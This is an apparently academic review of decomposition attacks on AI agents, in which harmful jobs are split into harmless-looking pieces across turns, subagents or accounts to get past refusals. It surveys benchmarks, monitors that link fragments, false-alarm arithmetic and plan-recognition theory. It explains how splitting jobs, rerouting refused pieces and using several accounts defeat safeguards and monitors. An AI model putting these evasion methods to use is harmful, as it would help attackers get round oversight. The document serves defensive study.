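Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafer in Many Turns*, had run a similar comparison and found a smaller effect. Their benchmark, MT-AgentRisk, splits each of 365 harmful tasks across about three messages. Splitting the tasks raised completion rates by an average of 16 percentage points across six models, with increases ranging from 8.8 points for DeepSeek-v3.2 to 27.1 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The refusal rate fell from 43.6% to 15.4% for Sonnet and from 66.3% to 50.4% for GPT-5.2.

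MT-AgentRisk differs in design because it keeps all the messages in one conversation, so by the last message the model has the earlier ones in its context and can in principle put them together. The tasks also differ, because Li and colleagues took most of theirs from existing benchmarks, whose designers hadn't meant anyone to divide them. A task that doesn't divide naturally may leave its purpose visible in one of the pieces. Only 30% of the tasks are divided in the sense used here, and the others keep the harmful instruction whole but disguise it.

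Kothamasu and colleagues ran three of their own agents on both benchmarks, so the choice of models cannot explain the difference between the benchmarks' results. The table shows the percentage of tasks refused.

| Agent | DecompBench, whole | DecompBench, divided | MT-AgentRisk, whole | MT-AgentRisk, spread out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3 | 5.7 | 46.0 | 24.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4 | 6.2 | 54.5 | 19.5 |
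| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8 | 1.8 | 20.3 | 7.4 |

The two closed models refused far more of DecompBench's whole tasks and fewer of its pieces, so their refusal rates dropped further. Both differences arise because the researchers gave the tasks a plainly harmful goal and steps that look routine. A result such as "division cuts refusals by 80 points" therefore depends partly on DecompBench's design, and a benchmark with vaguer goals or less routine-looking pieces would show a smaller drop for the same model.

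Who divides a task may also affect how often a model completes it. Li and colleagues asked four security experts to divide 25 tasks each, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's completion rate on those 100 tasks rose from 39% to 93%. On the full benchmark, where a model had written the messages, the rate was 72%. But the model-written versions reached 88% on a different sample of 100 tasks, so much of the experts' apparent advantage could come from which tasks they divided.

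### Division inside ordinary agent systems

In both benchmarks, someone sets out to deceive the agent, whereas *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when an honest user's system divides the work. Its 300 tasks start with an innocent instruction, and the danger is in the agent's surroundings, such as a phishing email it has to deal with. Working alone, Claude 4.5 Sonnet caused harm in at least one of three runs on 73.0% of the tasks. The figure was 92.7% when it worked as a subagent under a GPT-5 orchestrator, and nearly as high when Sonnet filled both roles.

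Sonnet still caused harm on most tasks when Ding and colleagues tried the obvious remedy of letting it read all the pieces together. They used 43 tasks that Sonnet had refused when working alone but had never refused as a subagent. It caused harm on 27.9% of them when given the user's original instruction again, and on 79.1% when given the orchestrator's full list of steps as a single text. The rate was 86.1% when Sonnet first worked out the user's aim from the steps and was then given its own answer as the instruction.

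They picked these tasks because the divided system had failed on every one, so the 79.1% is probably higher than it would be on a fair sample. The gap is still large, and clearing the context can't explain it, because Sonnet could see every step. Some of what had prompted Sonnet to refuse was in the original wording but missing from the orchestrator's steps.

Nearly all the refusals in that system came from the orchestrator, before it delegated any work. It also refused more often when it delegated in larger pieces. On a sample of 80 tasks, it refused 15 when it had to write one instruction covering the whole job and 5 when it wrote many small ones. *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting* (Arora, Joel and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that a subagent with a higher-level task keeps enough context to recognise harm, while one told only to click a button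 does not.

A refusal also helps only if it stops the whole system. Arora and colleagues describe a run in which one subagent received the full request and refused it. The orchestrator then passed the same request to another subagent, which did the work. Honest developers can fix this by making one refusal halt the job, but an attacker who writes the orchestrator has no reason to do so.

### The earlier argument about safe models

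Before any of these benchmarks existed, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) argued in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that an attacker could complete a harmful task by dividing it between two models. One is a strong model that refuses harmful requests, and the other is a weak model that accepts them but lacks skill. Many harmful tasks contain a hard but harmless part, which the strong model can do, and an easy but harmful part, which the weak model can do. The attacker can therefore get both parts done without either model doing anything it was built to avoid.

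The goal in the main experiment was to produce working code with a deliberate security hole. Claude 3 Opus never did so alone and Llama 2 70B did about 2% of the time, but together they succeeded in 43% of 300 cases. The gain was smaller for hacking scripts, where Mixtral 8x7B went from 11% alone to 22% with help from Opus. GPT-4 judged the code, so the exact rates are uncertain, but judging errors could explain the rise from 2% to 43% only if they strongly favored the combined models.

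Jones and colleagues also divided the jobs and gave all the parts to one model, but this barely raised the success rate. Opus's success rate on the insecure code stayed at zero because it refused one part that was still openly harmful. In DecompBench, a single model could do everything because nearly all the pieces looked harmless. Together, the results suggest that a strong model's refusals protect against a divided job only to the extent that the pieces that reveal its purpose are also the hard ones.

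Jones and colleagues concluded that "even a perfectly aligned frontier model" can enable harm, and that developers should test models in combination. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) formalizes this point by proving that two agents can each be safe on every input while the system they form is not.

### From a simulated company to a real campaign

DecompBench's tasks are synthetic, and only 12 of its 101 templates are about gaining or keeping unauthorised access. Nearly half are about audit tampering and financial crime. The agent can already use the company's services, so the tasks look more like misconduct by an employee and involve little of the scouting and breaking in that the retailer's thief would have to do first.

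The model that divided the tasks also had a description of the company's systems. A real intruder has to discover what is there and change the plan when a guess turns out wrong. Each discovery may force the attacker to write a new piece in a hurry, and hurried pieces probably reveal more about the attack's purpose. Real attackers don't always manage to make the pieces look innocent. For example, commercial models refused most of the BOSSAI operator's requests for help with attacks.

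Other features of the experiment make the attacker's task harder than it would be in reality. GPT-4o is an old model, and a newer one might divide the tasks better. When an agent refused a piece of a task, the task was never fully completed, but a real attacker could reword that piece or take it to another company's model.

DecompBench measures the agent's own behaviour, and its largest omission is a provider that compares the pieces of a task, links accounts and bans them. All the pieces of a task involve the same simulated company, so a provider that received them all might notice the repeated names. An attack that completes in the benchmark could fail in practice because the provider had banned the account by the second day.

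For these reasons, the 68% completion rate is not an estimate of how often real divided campaigns succeed. The comparison within each agent is more reliable. With the same tools and the same underlying goal, the same model refused nine in ten whole tasks but did most of the work when the goal was left out of the request. This makes it more plausible that dividing the work helped Hephaestus avoid refusals, though the comparison can't show that it did.

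### Whether refusing a harmless piece would be correct

Guard models and a human reviewer rated nearly all the pieces of the divided tasks as harmless, and the agent had little other information, so the low refusal rates don't necessarily show that it failed. If one in every thousand requests to review a settings file came from a thief, and the thief's wording matched everyone else's, a model that refused them all would turn away 999 honest people, such as the retailer's security tester, for each thief it stopped.

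So a higher refusal rate on divided tasks is not automatically better. GPT-5.6 Sol's 16.6% might mean that it picked up faint signs of harm that GPT-5-mini missed, or that it is warier of everything. To tell these apart, researchers would need the same pieces in the service of innocent jobs, and DecompBench has none. (DecomposedHarm, a dataset that *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) uses to test monitors, does pair 582 harmful divided tasks with 583 harmless ones.)

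Some defences prevent harm but also block ordinary work. Ding and colleagues tested MirrorGuard, which watches an agent's screen and reasoning and intervenes when it detects a risk. On 50 of their hardest tasks, it cut one agent's rate of harm from 100% to 24%. But it also refused 17 of 36 ordinary tasks, which would make the agent nearly useless in an office.

Li and colleagues got better results with a method called ToolShield. Before an agent starts using a new tool, it tries out risky uses in a sandbox, a sealed-off test system, and writes a list of lessons that is added to its context. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's refusals on the spread-out tasks rose from 15% to 73%, and it refused none of 170 ordinary tasks, though these were general tasks, not harmless ones that closely resembled the harmful sequences. The results are encouraging, but in MT-AgentRisk the evidence of harm builds up within one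 conversation, so the agent can apply the lessons to it. Nobody has shown that the method would help an agent that receives only one piece of a task.

An agent that overlooks evidence of a harmful purpose in its context has made a mistake, because it should have refused. If the context contains no such evidence, an agent that sorts the server list has behaved correctly, even if the list later helps a thief. Jones and colleagues give the example of a model that is only good at explaining things, such as what a server's logs show. It could help an attacker by simplifying complicated material enough for a weaker model to use, and it could help a defender spot the attacker in the same logs. They think developers should weigh those uses against each other when deciding whether to release a model, and no single call contains enough information for that decision.

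## Experiments with monitors that read many steps together

A single call in a divided job may not reveal the job's purpose, but a monitor can read several calls together. Researchers have tested such monitors on thousands of simulated tasks. The monitors usually recognise a harmful goal when one transcript contains all the pieces, but they do much worse when they have to find the pieces first. Even when they do well, they would raise more false alarms than people could review.

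### One conversation read from the beginning

*Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* introduced DecomposedHarm, a set of 4,634 tasks covering agent work, question answering and image generation. Each task has a version divided into harmless-looking steps, and attacks using these versions succeeded against GPT-4o 87% of the time on average. The proposed defence is a small, cheap model that judges all of the user's requests so far, together, each time a new one arrives.

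The best version of this monitor had a defence success rate of 93%. It outperformed Meta's guard model Llama Guard 4 and the OpenAI reasoning model o3-mini, while cutting costs by 90% and delay by 50%. The paper calls this kind of defence "surprisingly easy".

A smaller study, *Monitoring LLM Agents for Sequentially Contextual Harm*, had less encouraging results. On 50 agent tasks, the best monitors were 86% accurate at telling malicious jobs from harmless ones, and accuracy fell sharply when unrelated harmless subtasks were mixed in. By contrast, DecomposedHarm's monitor still performed well when testers added many random tasks. In the smaller study, more capable models were not necessarily better monitors, and neither simple prompt changes nor using several monitors together reliably helped.

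### The Oxford benchmark and the harm window

In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, three University of Oxford researchers tested 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 transcripts. For the divided tasks, they took the users' requests from DecomposedHarm and had Gemma 4, an open Google model, write the agent's replies and invent the results of its tool calls.

Recall is the share of harmful runs that a monitor flags. A monitor that flags everything has a recall of 100%, so the researchers report recall at settings that flag no more than 10% of harmless runs. The AUC ("area under the curve") is the chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen harmful run a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. It doesn't depend on a particular setting.

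Neither of these measures when the flag comes, which matters because nobody can take back stolen data. The researchers therefore marked a "harm window" in each harmful run, from when the agent first commits to a harmful act until it carries out the overall goal. In one 72-message run, the agent drafts a phishing email at message 14 and commits to sending it at message 25. It collects passwords from the replies, logs in, and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68, so the window runs from message 25 to 68. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls inside the window.

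The table shows results on divided tasks for four of the monitors, all running on Gemma 4.

| What the monitor reads and judges | AUC | Recall | First flag in the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message only | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| The whole conversation, judging the tasks together | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| The whole conversation, judging the agent's latest action | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% |
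| Suspicious quotations that another model call picked out of the conversation | 0.953 | 93.2% | 49.5% |

Reading the whole conversation cut the share of missed runs from about 22% to 4%, so the goal is easier to recognise when the steps are seen together. Even a 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 reached an AUC of 0.94 when it read the whole conversation, which supports DecomposedHarm's finding about cheap monitors.

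But the monitor that read one message at a time already caught 78%, which suggests that many of these tasks contain a step that looks bad alone, such as drafting a phishing email. In DecompBench, guard models rated about 97% of the pieces harmless. The two figures measure different things, but they are a reason to expect lower recall on jobs divided as carefully as DecompBench's.

The Oxford tests also bear on the disagreement about harmless requests. In one set of runs, the researchers inserted a harmless request into about half of the gaps between harmful ones. Recall fell by at most five percentage points with either of the two models they used for the full set of monitors. But the dilution was mild, because harmful requests still outnumbered harmless ones.

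With four of DecomposedHarm's own prompts, all of which included worked examples, the monitor gave the highest possible suspicion score to between 10% and 31% of harmless runs, so no threshold could keep false alarms within the 10% limit. With a simpler prompt that had no examples, it caught 94% of harmful runs within that limit.

### Early flags and refusals

Even the best monitors placed their first flag inside the harm window only about half the time. Nearly all the other flags came too early. The monitor that judged the tasks together flagged 57% of harmful runs before the window opened, often on the user's message just before the agent's first harmful commitment. Starting the window four messages earlier raised the share of well-timed flags by 14 to 27 percentage points for the monitors compared.

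They also chose the settings in this test using the same harmless runs on which they measured false positives. When they instead chose the settings in advance using separate runs, the share of well-timed flags on Gemma fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

An early flag can prevent harm. If a monitor flagged the thief at the server list and the provider stopped the work, the retailer's customer data would be safe. But a reviewer who opened the case at that point would find only a server list, which is not a good reason to ban anyone. The researchers inspected 21 early flags and found that many fell on preparatory steps that caused no direct harm. In one case, nothing harmful had yet appeared.

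Monitors also flagged many runs that ended in a refusal. The researchers made 1,644 copies of harmful runs, each ending in a refusal at some point in the task. When the agent refused at the first harmful step, monitors that judged its actions still flagged 28% to 48% of the copies on most models. The monitor that judged the tasks together gave the refusal message a suspicion score of 8.0 to 9.3 out of 10 on all but the smallest model, apparently because the message named the harm the agent was refusing to do.

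The Oxford researchers count these flags as false positives because the agent did nothing harmful. That makes sense for a monitor meant to stop an agent, but a provider looking for attackers can still use a refused request as a lead, since the person who made it may try again elsewhere.

These experiments put every piece of a task in one conversation, but a harness can start a fresh context for each piece, which leaves no combined record for the monitor to read. For systems with several agents, the Oxford researchers suggest watching the orchestrator's transcript, because it contains every request the orchestrator sends. That would work if the orchestrator is a model whose provider runs the monitor, but the provider has no such transcript if the orchestrator is a script on the thief's computer.

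The harness could instead pass each subagent a short note about what the user seemed to be doing in earlier steps. This might help in an honest company's system, but an attacker who writes the harness can leave the note out.

### Keeping a memory of each user

A provider can recover some of the missing record by storing what each user asked in earlier sessions. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) compared two kinds of memory on biology and cybersecurity questions that safety-trained models refuse to answer directly. The harmless queries came from splitting up questions on similar subjects that the models do answer, so the subject alone couldn't identify an attacker.

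A rolling window keeps a user's most recent queries, up to about 100. It worked well when half the queries were harmful, but a long run of harmless queries pushed the harmful ones out of the window. A buffer instead keeps the most suspicious queries, however old they are. Brown and colleagues kept up to 30 queries from histories of 10 to 400 and had a model judge them together. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, the AUC rose from 0.71 when classifying single queries to 0.86 when classifying users. With a smaller guard model, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. False positives still increased considerably when most of an attacker's queries were harmless.

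The buffer ranks queries by how suspicious each one looks alone, so it can miss divided work, whose fragments look harmless if they are well made. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) makes this objection and proposes keeping a list of what each user has obtained. Experts first write down the components that each kind of attack needs. After every session, a model reads the agent's outputs and adds any of these components they contain to the user's list, where they stay permanently. The system flags a user who has collected enough of the components for any one attack.

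To produce attacks for the test, Isak and Dressman gave nine models two harmful jobs, one of them building a phishing kit. An attack counted as successful if it produced at least half the items on a checklist. Attacks succeeded 18.7% of the time when the whole job arrived in one message, 26% when the pieces arrived over one conversation, and 37.4% when each piece went to a new session. This increase is an average across the models, and dividing the job made little difference for two of them.

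They then compared three detectors on 336 scenarios, all using the same model. A detector that judged each session separately caught 44.6% of the attacks. One that kept the 20 most suspicious messages across sessions caught 72.0%, and Magnet caught 75.0%. Both kinds of memory helped a great deal, but the gap between them is too small to show which is better. Magnet held up better when the history contained many copies of the same messages, which can fill the other detector's 20 places and crowd out everything else.

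Magnet can detect only attacks whose components an expert has already listed. It also works only if all the sessions carry the same user ID, and Isak and Dressman assume the attacker doesn't spread the work over several accounts.

*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) tested Claude models as monitors on two sets of 54 scenarios. In one set, a rewriting step had softened the wording so that some attacks were visible only across sessions. A monitor that read every message from every session in order caught about half as many attacks on that set as on the other. The logs fitted easily into the context window, so missing text can't explain the drop. A version that first selected the 50 most telling fragments was the only one whose recall held up on both sets.

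One researcher at a start-up ran this small test, using one family of models and first-draft prompts. But it suggests that showing a monitor all the pieces of a campaign together is not enough if the monitor has to find them among hundreds of ordinary messages.

### Looking for one campaign across many accounts

A monitor that tracks each user separately fails when an attacker uses several accounts or stolen keys, as attackers did in some of the campaigns that providers reported. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor built for this case. In the test attacks, a planning model divided hard problems from hacking competitions among subagents.

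The monitor first gives each request a suspicion score, as an ordinary monitor would. It then converts the text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and groups the request with similar ones from any account. Most requests go no further, and about 99% of traffic passes with almost no extra delay. When a group contains enough mildly suspicious requests, or a new request is suspicious enough on its own, a language model reads the group's most suspicious requests together and decides whether they belong to an attack.

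The table compares this monitor with one that reads a single context at a time. A campaign counts as caught if the monitor blocks any of its harmful requests.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Single context | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Single context | 55% | 1.47% |
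| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Reading across accounts helped at both levels of traffic, but recall was lower when there were more harmless conversations in the background. A real service would probably have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. For comparison, the single-context monitor caught nearly every attack that stayed in one context, at a false-positive rate of 5%.

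In this study, six testers who fully knew how the monitor worked also spent two months trying to get past it. They found that differences in vocabulary could split one attack among several groups, so the researchers changed the monitor to compare each request with several related groups. The testers tended to reuse variants of the same approach under different user IDs, which helped the monitor catch them.

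*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) goes further and assumes that the provider has no account data. The researchers trained a model to place requests that serve the same harmful goal close together, even if their topics differ. A second model, without that training, helps keep harmless users with similar interests from being grouped with attackers. On 3.62 million requests, TwinGate detected more than 76% of harmful goals and flagged fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests.

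That is by far the lowest false-positive rate in these studies, but the test may have been too easy. The harmful goals came from safety benchmarks and the harmless requests came mainly from general collections of instructions and chats, so TwinGate may have done well partly by learning which topics are dangerous.

Bowen Sun, who led that work, then took part in a harder test, described in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built 91 harmful programming tasks and collected 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of code the attacks needed. They allowed a monitor to block at most 1% of those matching requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic.

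In the main test, the best monitor within those limits stopped about 2% of attacks. TwinGate blocked nothing at the setting the researchers had chosen for it. Even a monitor given perfect information about what each request provided had to block 22% of the matching harmless requests to stop every attack. A hypothetical monitor that was also given the identity of whoever was combining the answers stopped every attack without blocking any harmless requests.

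What was missing in this test was therefore information about who would use the answers, which could not be learned by reading the requests more carefully. Sun and colleagues found that a useful defence was possible if harmless users returned under recognisable identities and the attacker had only one try, but that the defence lost its advantage once attackers could retry.

Each approach depends on something to bring the pieces together, and each has conditions under which it fails.

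| Study | What brings the pieces together | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| DecomposedHarm and the Oxford benchmark | They are all in one conversation | Each piece has a fresh context |
| Brown and colleagues, 2025, and Isak and Dressman | One user account | The attacker uses several accounts |
| Azarafrooz | A log of all sessions | The log leaves out some of the work |
| Brown and colleagues, 2026 | Similar content across accounts | The pieces have little in common |
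| Sun and colleagues, TwinGate | A trained estimate of shared intent | Harmless users ask for the same pieces |

None of them can use pieces that the attacker sends elsewhere.

### False alarms in a million sessions

Harmful sessions are rare in real traffic, so a false-positive rate of 10% is a bigger problem there than it may seem in a benchmark where about half the runs are harmful. Suppose a provider handles a million sessions and 100 of them are malicious, a figure chosen for easy arithmetic because nobody knows the true number.

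A monitor with 96% recall, close to the best in the Oxford tests, would catch 96 of the 100 attacks. With a false-positive rate of 10%, it would also flag 99,990 of the 999,900 harmless sessions. A reviewer would have to open more than 1,000 flagged sessions, on average, to find one real attack.

The table keeps recall at 96% and changes only the false-positive rate. The last column assumes that each case takes ten minutes to review.

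| False-positive rate | False alarms | Cases reviewed per real attack | Total review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99,990 | 1,043 | 16,681 hours |
| 1% | 9,999 | 105 | 1,683 hours |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 11 | 183 hours |
| 0.01% | 100 | 2 | 33 hours |

If the million sessions were one day's traffic, a monitor that raised false alarms on 10% of harmless sessions would require more than 2,000 people reviewing cases for eight hours a day. A rate of 0.1% would require about 23 people, and 0.01% about four. Human review therefore starts to look feasible at a rate of around 0.1%, a hundred times stricter than the Oxford limit.

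A provider can't always reduce false positives enough by making the monitor less sensitive. Less sensitive settings usually catch fewer attacks, so the 96% in the table is optimistic. With some monitors, any setting that flags attacks also flags too many harmless runs. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* reports six results for its three main monitors on Gemma, covering divided tasks and a different type of attack. In five of the six, no setting that flagged anything could keep false positives to 2%, because too many harmless runs received the top score.

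Precision, the share of flags that are correct, can also be misleadingly high in a balanced test. Magnet's published scores imply a precision of about 95%. If half of its test scenarios were attacks, its false-positive rate was roughly 4%. Among a million users with 100 attackers, the same detector would catch 75 attackers and flag about 40,000 harmless users, so its precision would be about 0.2%.

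TwinGate's reported rate comes closest to being workable. If each request is treated as a session for comparison, TwinGate would catch 76 of the 100 and raise about 2,000 false alarms. But the later test with matching harmless requests gives good reason to doubt that this rate would hold in real traffic.

Providers can use monitors in stages, with a less expensive monitor passing suspicious cases to a more accurate one. If the second monitor clears 99% of the false alarms and flags 90% of the real attacks it receives, the 99,990 false alarms would shrink to about 1,000, and 86 of the 100 attacks would still be flagged. This assumes that the two monitors make different mistakes, but both may flag the same harmless work.

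The retailer's hired tester is a likely example. Brown and colleagues treated hacking-competition tasks as forbidden and used ordinary coding and web work as the harmless background, so their results don't show how well a monitor can tell a tester from a thief.

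## What theory says can be inferred from fragments

A monitor can tell the retailer's hired tester from a thief only if the two leave different evidence. Probability theory shows how much a set of fragments can reveal about the job they came from, and that some questions can't be answered from any number of fragments.

### Bayes' rule and the six fragments

Bayes' rule is the formula for updating a belief when new evidence arrives. It is simplest in terms of odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false:

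odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds of the claim unchanged. If 30% of thefts and 20% of honest jobs include a request to sort a server list, that request has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favour of theft.

Suppose the odds that a job is a theft are 1 to 10,000, about the same rate as 100 malicious sessions in a million, and that each of the six fragments is 1.5 times as likely to appear in a theft as in an honest job. (These figures are invented.) A model that receives only one fragment can raise its estimate of the probability of theft to about 1 in 6,700. A monitor that has all six can multiply the ratios if the fragments are independent, which gives a factor of about 11.4 and raises the probability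 to about 1 in 880. A reviewer would then have to open about 880 cases, on average, to find one theft. Reaching even odds would take 23 independent fragments of the same strength.

One strong fact can outweigh many weak ones. Suppose the files are going to a server that investigators have already tied to a criminal group, and that this happens in half of all thefts but only one in 1,000 honest jobs. This fact has a likelihood ratio of 500. Together with the six fragments, it raises the probability of theft to about 36%.

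### When fragments depend on one another

Fragments are independent if the presence of one doesn't change the chance of another, when thefts and honest jobs are considered separately. Requests from the same job rarely meet this condition.

For example, thieves might be 1.5 times as likely as honest users to run a certain free toolkit that always sends the same six requests. The first request would reveal the toolkit and the other five would add no information, so the correct factor for all six would be 1.5, and the probability of theft would stay at 1 in 6,700. A monitor that multiplied by 1.5 for each request would overestimate the odds more than sevenfold.

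Dependence between fragments can also make them more informative together than apart. Suppose 10% of thefts and 10% of honest jobs include a login check, and the same is true of file transfers. Each request then has a ratio of 1. But if 8% of thefts and 1% of honest jobs include both, the pair has a ratio of 8. A monitor that scored the requests separately would miss this, which may help explain why monitors in the experiments recognised more attacks when they read whole conversations.

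The exact method multiplies the ratio for the first fragment by the ratio for the second among jobs that already contain the first, and continues in the same way. This takes much more data than estimating six separate ratios, because six fragments that may each be present or absent form 64 combinations. An analyst would need enough known thefts to estimate how often each combination occurs.

### Why more fragments do not establish permission

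The comparison so far has treated all honest work as one category, but the result changes when authorised tests are separated out. Suppose that of every 10,000 jobs, 9,900 are ordinary maintenance, 99 are authorised tests and one is a theft. Also assume that each fragment is equally likely in a test and a theft, five times as likely in either as in maintenance, and independent of the other fragments within each category.

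| Kind of job | Before any fragments | After six fragments | After ten fragments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary maintenance | 99% | 0.6% | 0.001% |
| Authorised test | 0.99% | 98.4% | 99.0% |
| Theft | 0.01% | 0.99% | 1.00% |

After six fragments, the monitor can be more than 99% sure that the goal is to probe the network for weaknesses. The probability of theft has risen a hundredfold, but only because the fragments have nearly ruled out maintenance. It can't rise above 1%, because there were 99 tests for every theft at the start and the fragments don't help distinguish tests from thefts.

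If a set of fragments is exactly as probable in a test as in a theft, its likelihood ratio is 1, so seeing it doesn't change the odds between the two. If the same is true of every larger set, collecting more fragments doesn't help. Any rule based on the fragments alone, however capable the model applying it, will then flag tests and thefts at the same rate, so a monitor that caught 96% of these thieves would also flag 96% of the testers.

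The condition is hard to meet because it covers everything the monitor can see, including the order and timing of the requests and where the files go. Having each request look harmless isn't enough. *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026), a mathematical analysis of agents that run in loops, relies on a similar condition for its result about fragmented attacks. It states that the condition is an assumption about the monitor's complete view over a whole episode and doesn't follow from the messages looking harmless.

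Real thieves often won't match testers this closely, as the credential thief's list of 90 million web addresses shows. When they do, only evidence from outside the job can distinguish thieves from testers.

### Recognising a plan from its steps

Plan recognition, the study of how to infer people's goals from their actions, began long before language models. Geib and Goldman (2001) write in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition for Hostile Agents* that a 1986 paper by Kautz and Allen framed almost all of the work that followed. Kautz and Allen looked for the smallest set of goals that would explain every observed action.

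*A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation* (Kautz, 1991) gives the example of someone who gets a gun and goes to a bank. The gun could be for hunting or robbery, and the trip to the bank could be for robbery or cashing a cheque. The person could be a robber, but could also be a hunter who needs cash. In Kautz's theory, robbery follows only if one assumes that, without evidence to the contrary, all the actions belong to one plan.

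An AI provider makes the same assumption when it links requests. Requests in one session may well serve a single plan, but requests from different accounts usually don't, so a monitor that combined them freely would mistake unrelated hunters and bank customers for bank robbers. Kautz also acknowledges that the theory can't account for how common each plan is, even though people cash cheques more often than they rob banks.

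Geib and Goldman extended plan recognition to people who hide some of their actions. Their example is a computer intruder who may want to steal information, vandalise a website or just gather information. All three plans begin with reconnaissance, so an observer who sees only reconnaissance can't rule any of them out. Their program also infers steps that nobody saw. It infers a break-in from a later action that requires one, and it infers from missing logs that someone deleted them.

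In one case, the observer sees a break-in and later finds the logs deleted. Allowing for up to three unseen actions, the program finds nine possible sequences of events. Theft and vandalism explain the same number of these sequences, so the two goals remain equally likely. The program's list of goals doesn't include an authorised test, so it would classify a hired tester as a thief or a vandal if the tester left the same traces.

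A list of known plans also can't cover a new one. Ramírez and Geffner (2009), in *Plan Recognition as Planning*, removed the need for such a list by using planning software, which finds the cheapest sequence of actions that achieves a goal. A goal explains the observed actions if at least one of its cheapest plans includes them. In a later paper, *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, they used Bayes' rule to give each goal a probability. The probability of the observed actions under a goal comes from this formula:

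P(actions given goal) ÷ P(other behaviour given goal) = e^(−β × cost difference)

The cost difference is the lowest cost of any plan that includes the actions minus the lowest cost of any plan that doesn't. The constant β measures how strongly people prefer lower-cost plans.

Suppose someone on a street grid takes one step north, and the possible destinations are to the north-west, due north and north-east. The step is on a shortest route to all three. It is better evidence for due north, though, because someone going there would lose two steps by starting in any other direction, while someone going north-west could start west, or someone going north-east could start east, without losing any. If the destinations were equally likely beforehand and β is 1, the formula gives due north a probability of about 47% and each of the others about 27%.

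Ramírez and Geffner also ran a test on computer intrusions with 15 possible goals. Once their most exact planner had half the actions, it singled out the correct goal every time. But they supplied the 15 goals in advance and treated them as equally likely.

Language models can be worse than older software at inferring a goal from observed actions. Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, tested four models on standard planning problems with an average of about 14 possible goals. When the models could see every action, GPT-5.4 ranked the correct goal first, sometimes tied with others, in 78.5% of cases. A conventional program that counts how many of each goal's necessary steps have occurred did so in 98.8%. GPT-4o was right about 44% of the time with a tenth of the actions and about 45% with all of them, so extra evidence hardly helped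 it. The small open model gpt-oss-20b reached 96.9%, so not all language models have this weakness. But a model may still fail to combine fragments that together identify the goal.

### How many steps before the goal shows

Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014), in *Goal Recognition Design*, asked how long someone can act before an observer can be sure of their goal. Their measure, worst-case distinctiveness, is the largest number of steps someone can take while still following a best plan for more than one goal. In their example, a passenger heading for one of two airport gates can walk four steps straight ahead before having to turn left or right, so the measure is 4. A well-placed barrier makes passengers choose at the start, without making either route longer, and reduces the measure to 0.

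The same measure can describe a simplified version of the retailer's case, in which each plan has a fixed order.

| Goal | Steps in order |
|---|---|
| Inventory | Sort the server list, review a configuration, write a report |
| Authorised test | Sort the server list, review a configuration, check logins, summarise a database, move files, write a report |
| Theft | The same six steps as the test |

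The inventory and the test share their first two steps, so an observer can tell them apart at the third. The test and the theft share all six steps, so the observer never finds out which of those two it was. Worst-case distinctiveness for the whole set is therefore 6, the length of the longest plan. Keren and colleagues prove that at most one goal can still fit once an observer has seen more actions than this measure, but that result doesn't help here because no plan has a seventh action.

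The earlier studies assume that people take the best route, that every action has a predictable result, and that the observer sees everything. A real intruder makes mistakes, and may send some of the work to another company's model, where the observer can't see it. Later studies relax some of these assumptions. *Goal Recognition Design with Nonobservable Actions* counts the steps someone can take before the visible part of the path reveals the goal, and proposes adding sensors to reduce that number. *Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents using Machine Learning* (2024) extends this measure to people who don't choose the best route.

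A provider could try a version of the airport barrier by requiring, early in a job, something that a hired tester can supply and a thief can't, such as proof of permission.

### Judging outputs one at a time

Plan recognition assumes that an observer has several actions to compare, but many safety filters check one piece of text at a time. Such a filter replaces any output that breaks the provider's rules. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that it can't rule out harmful combinations of permitted outputs. A user can ask for the harmless parts of a malicious program in separate conversations and put them together elsewhere. When the filter checks one part, it has neither the other parts nor the user's plan for combining them, so it could classify every output correctly and still let the whole program through.

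The argument requires a user who knows which parts to ask for and how to assemble them. Without that requirement, it would imply that even supplying single letters is dangerous, because every harmful text consists of harmless letters. Glukhov and colleagues point out that a user who could put the letters in the right order would already know the text. They conclude that the practical risk depends on the case.

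A provider could avoid the problem by limiting the model to a fixed list of replies and checking every combination of them, but the model would then be little more than a lookup table, and even 30 replies form more than a billion combinations.

The paper also appeals to Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can correctly decide for every program, from its text alone, whether it will behave in a forbidden way. This is weaker support for the claim about filters because, as the paper acknowledges, the theorem applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory.

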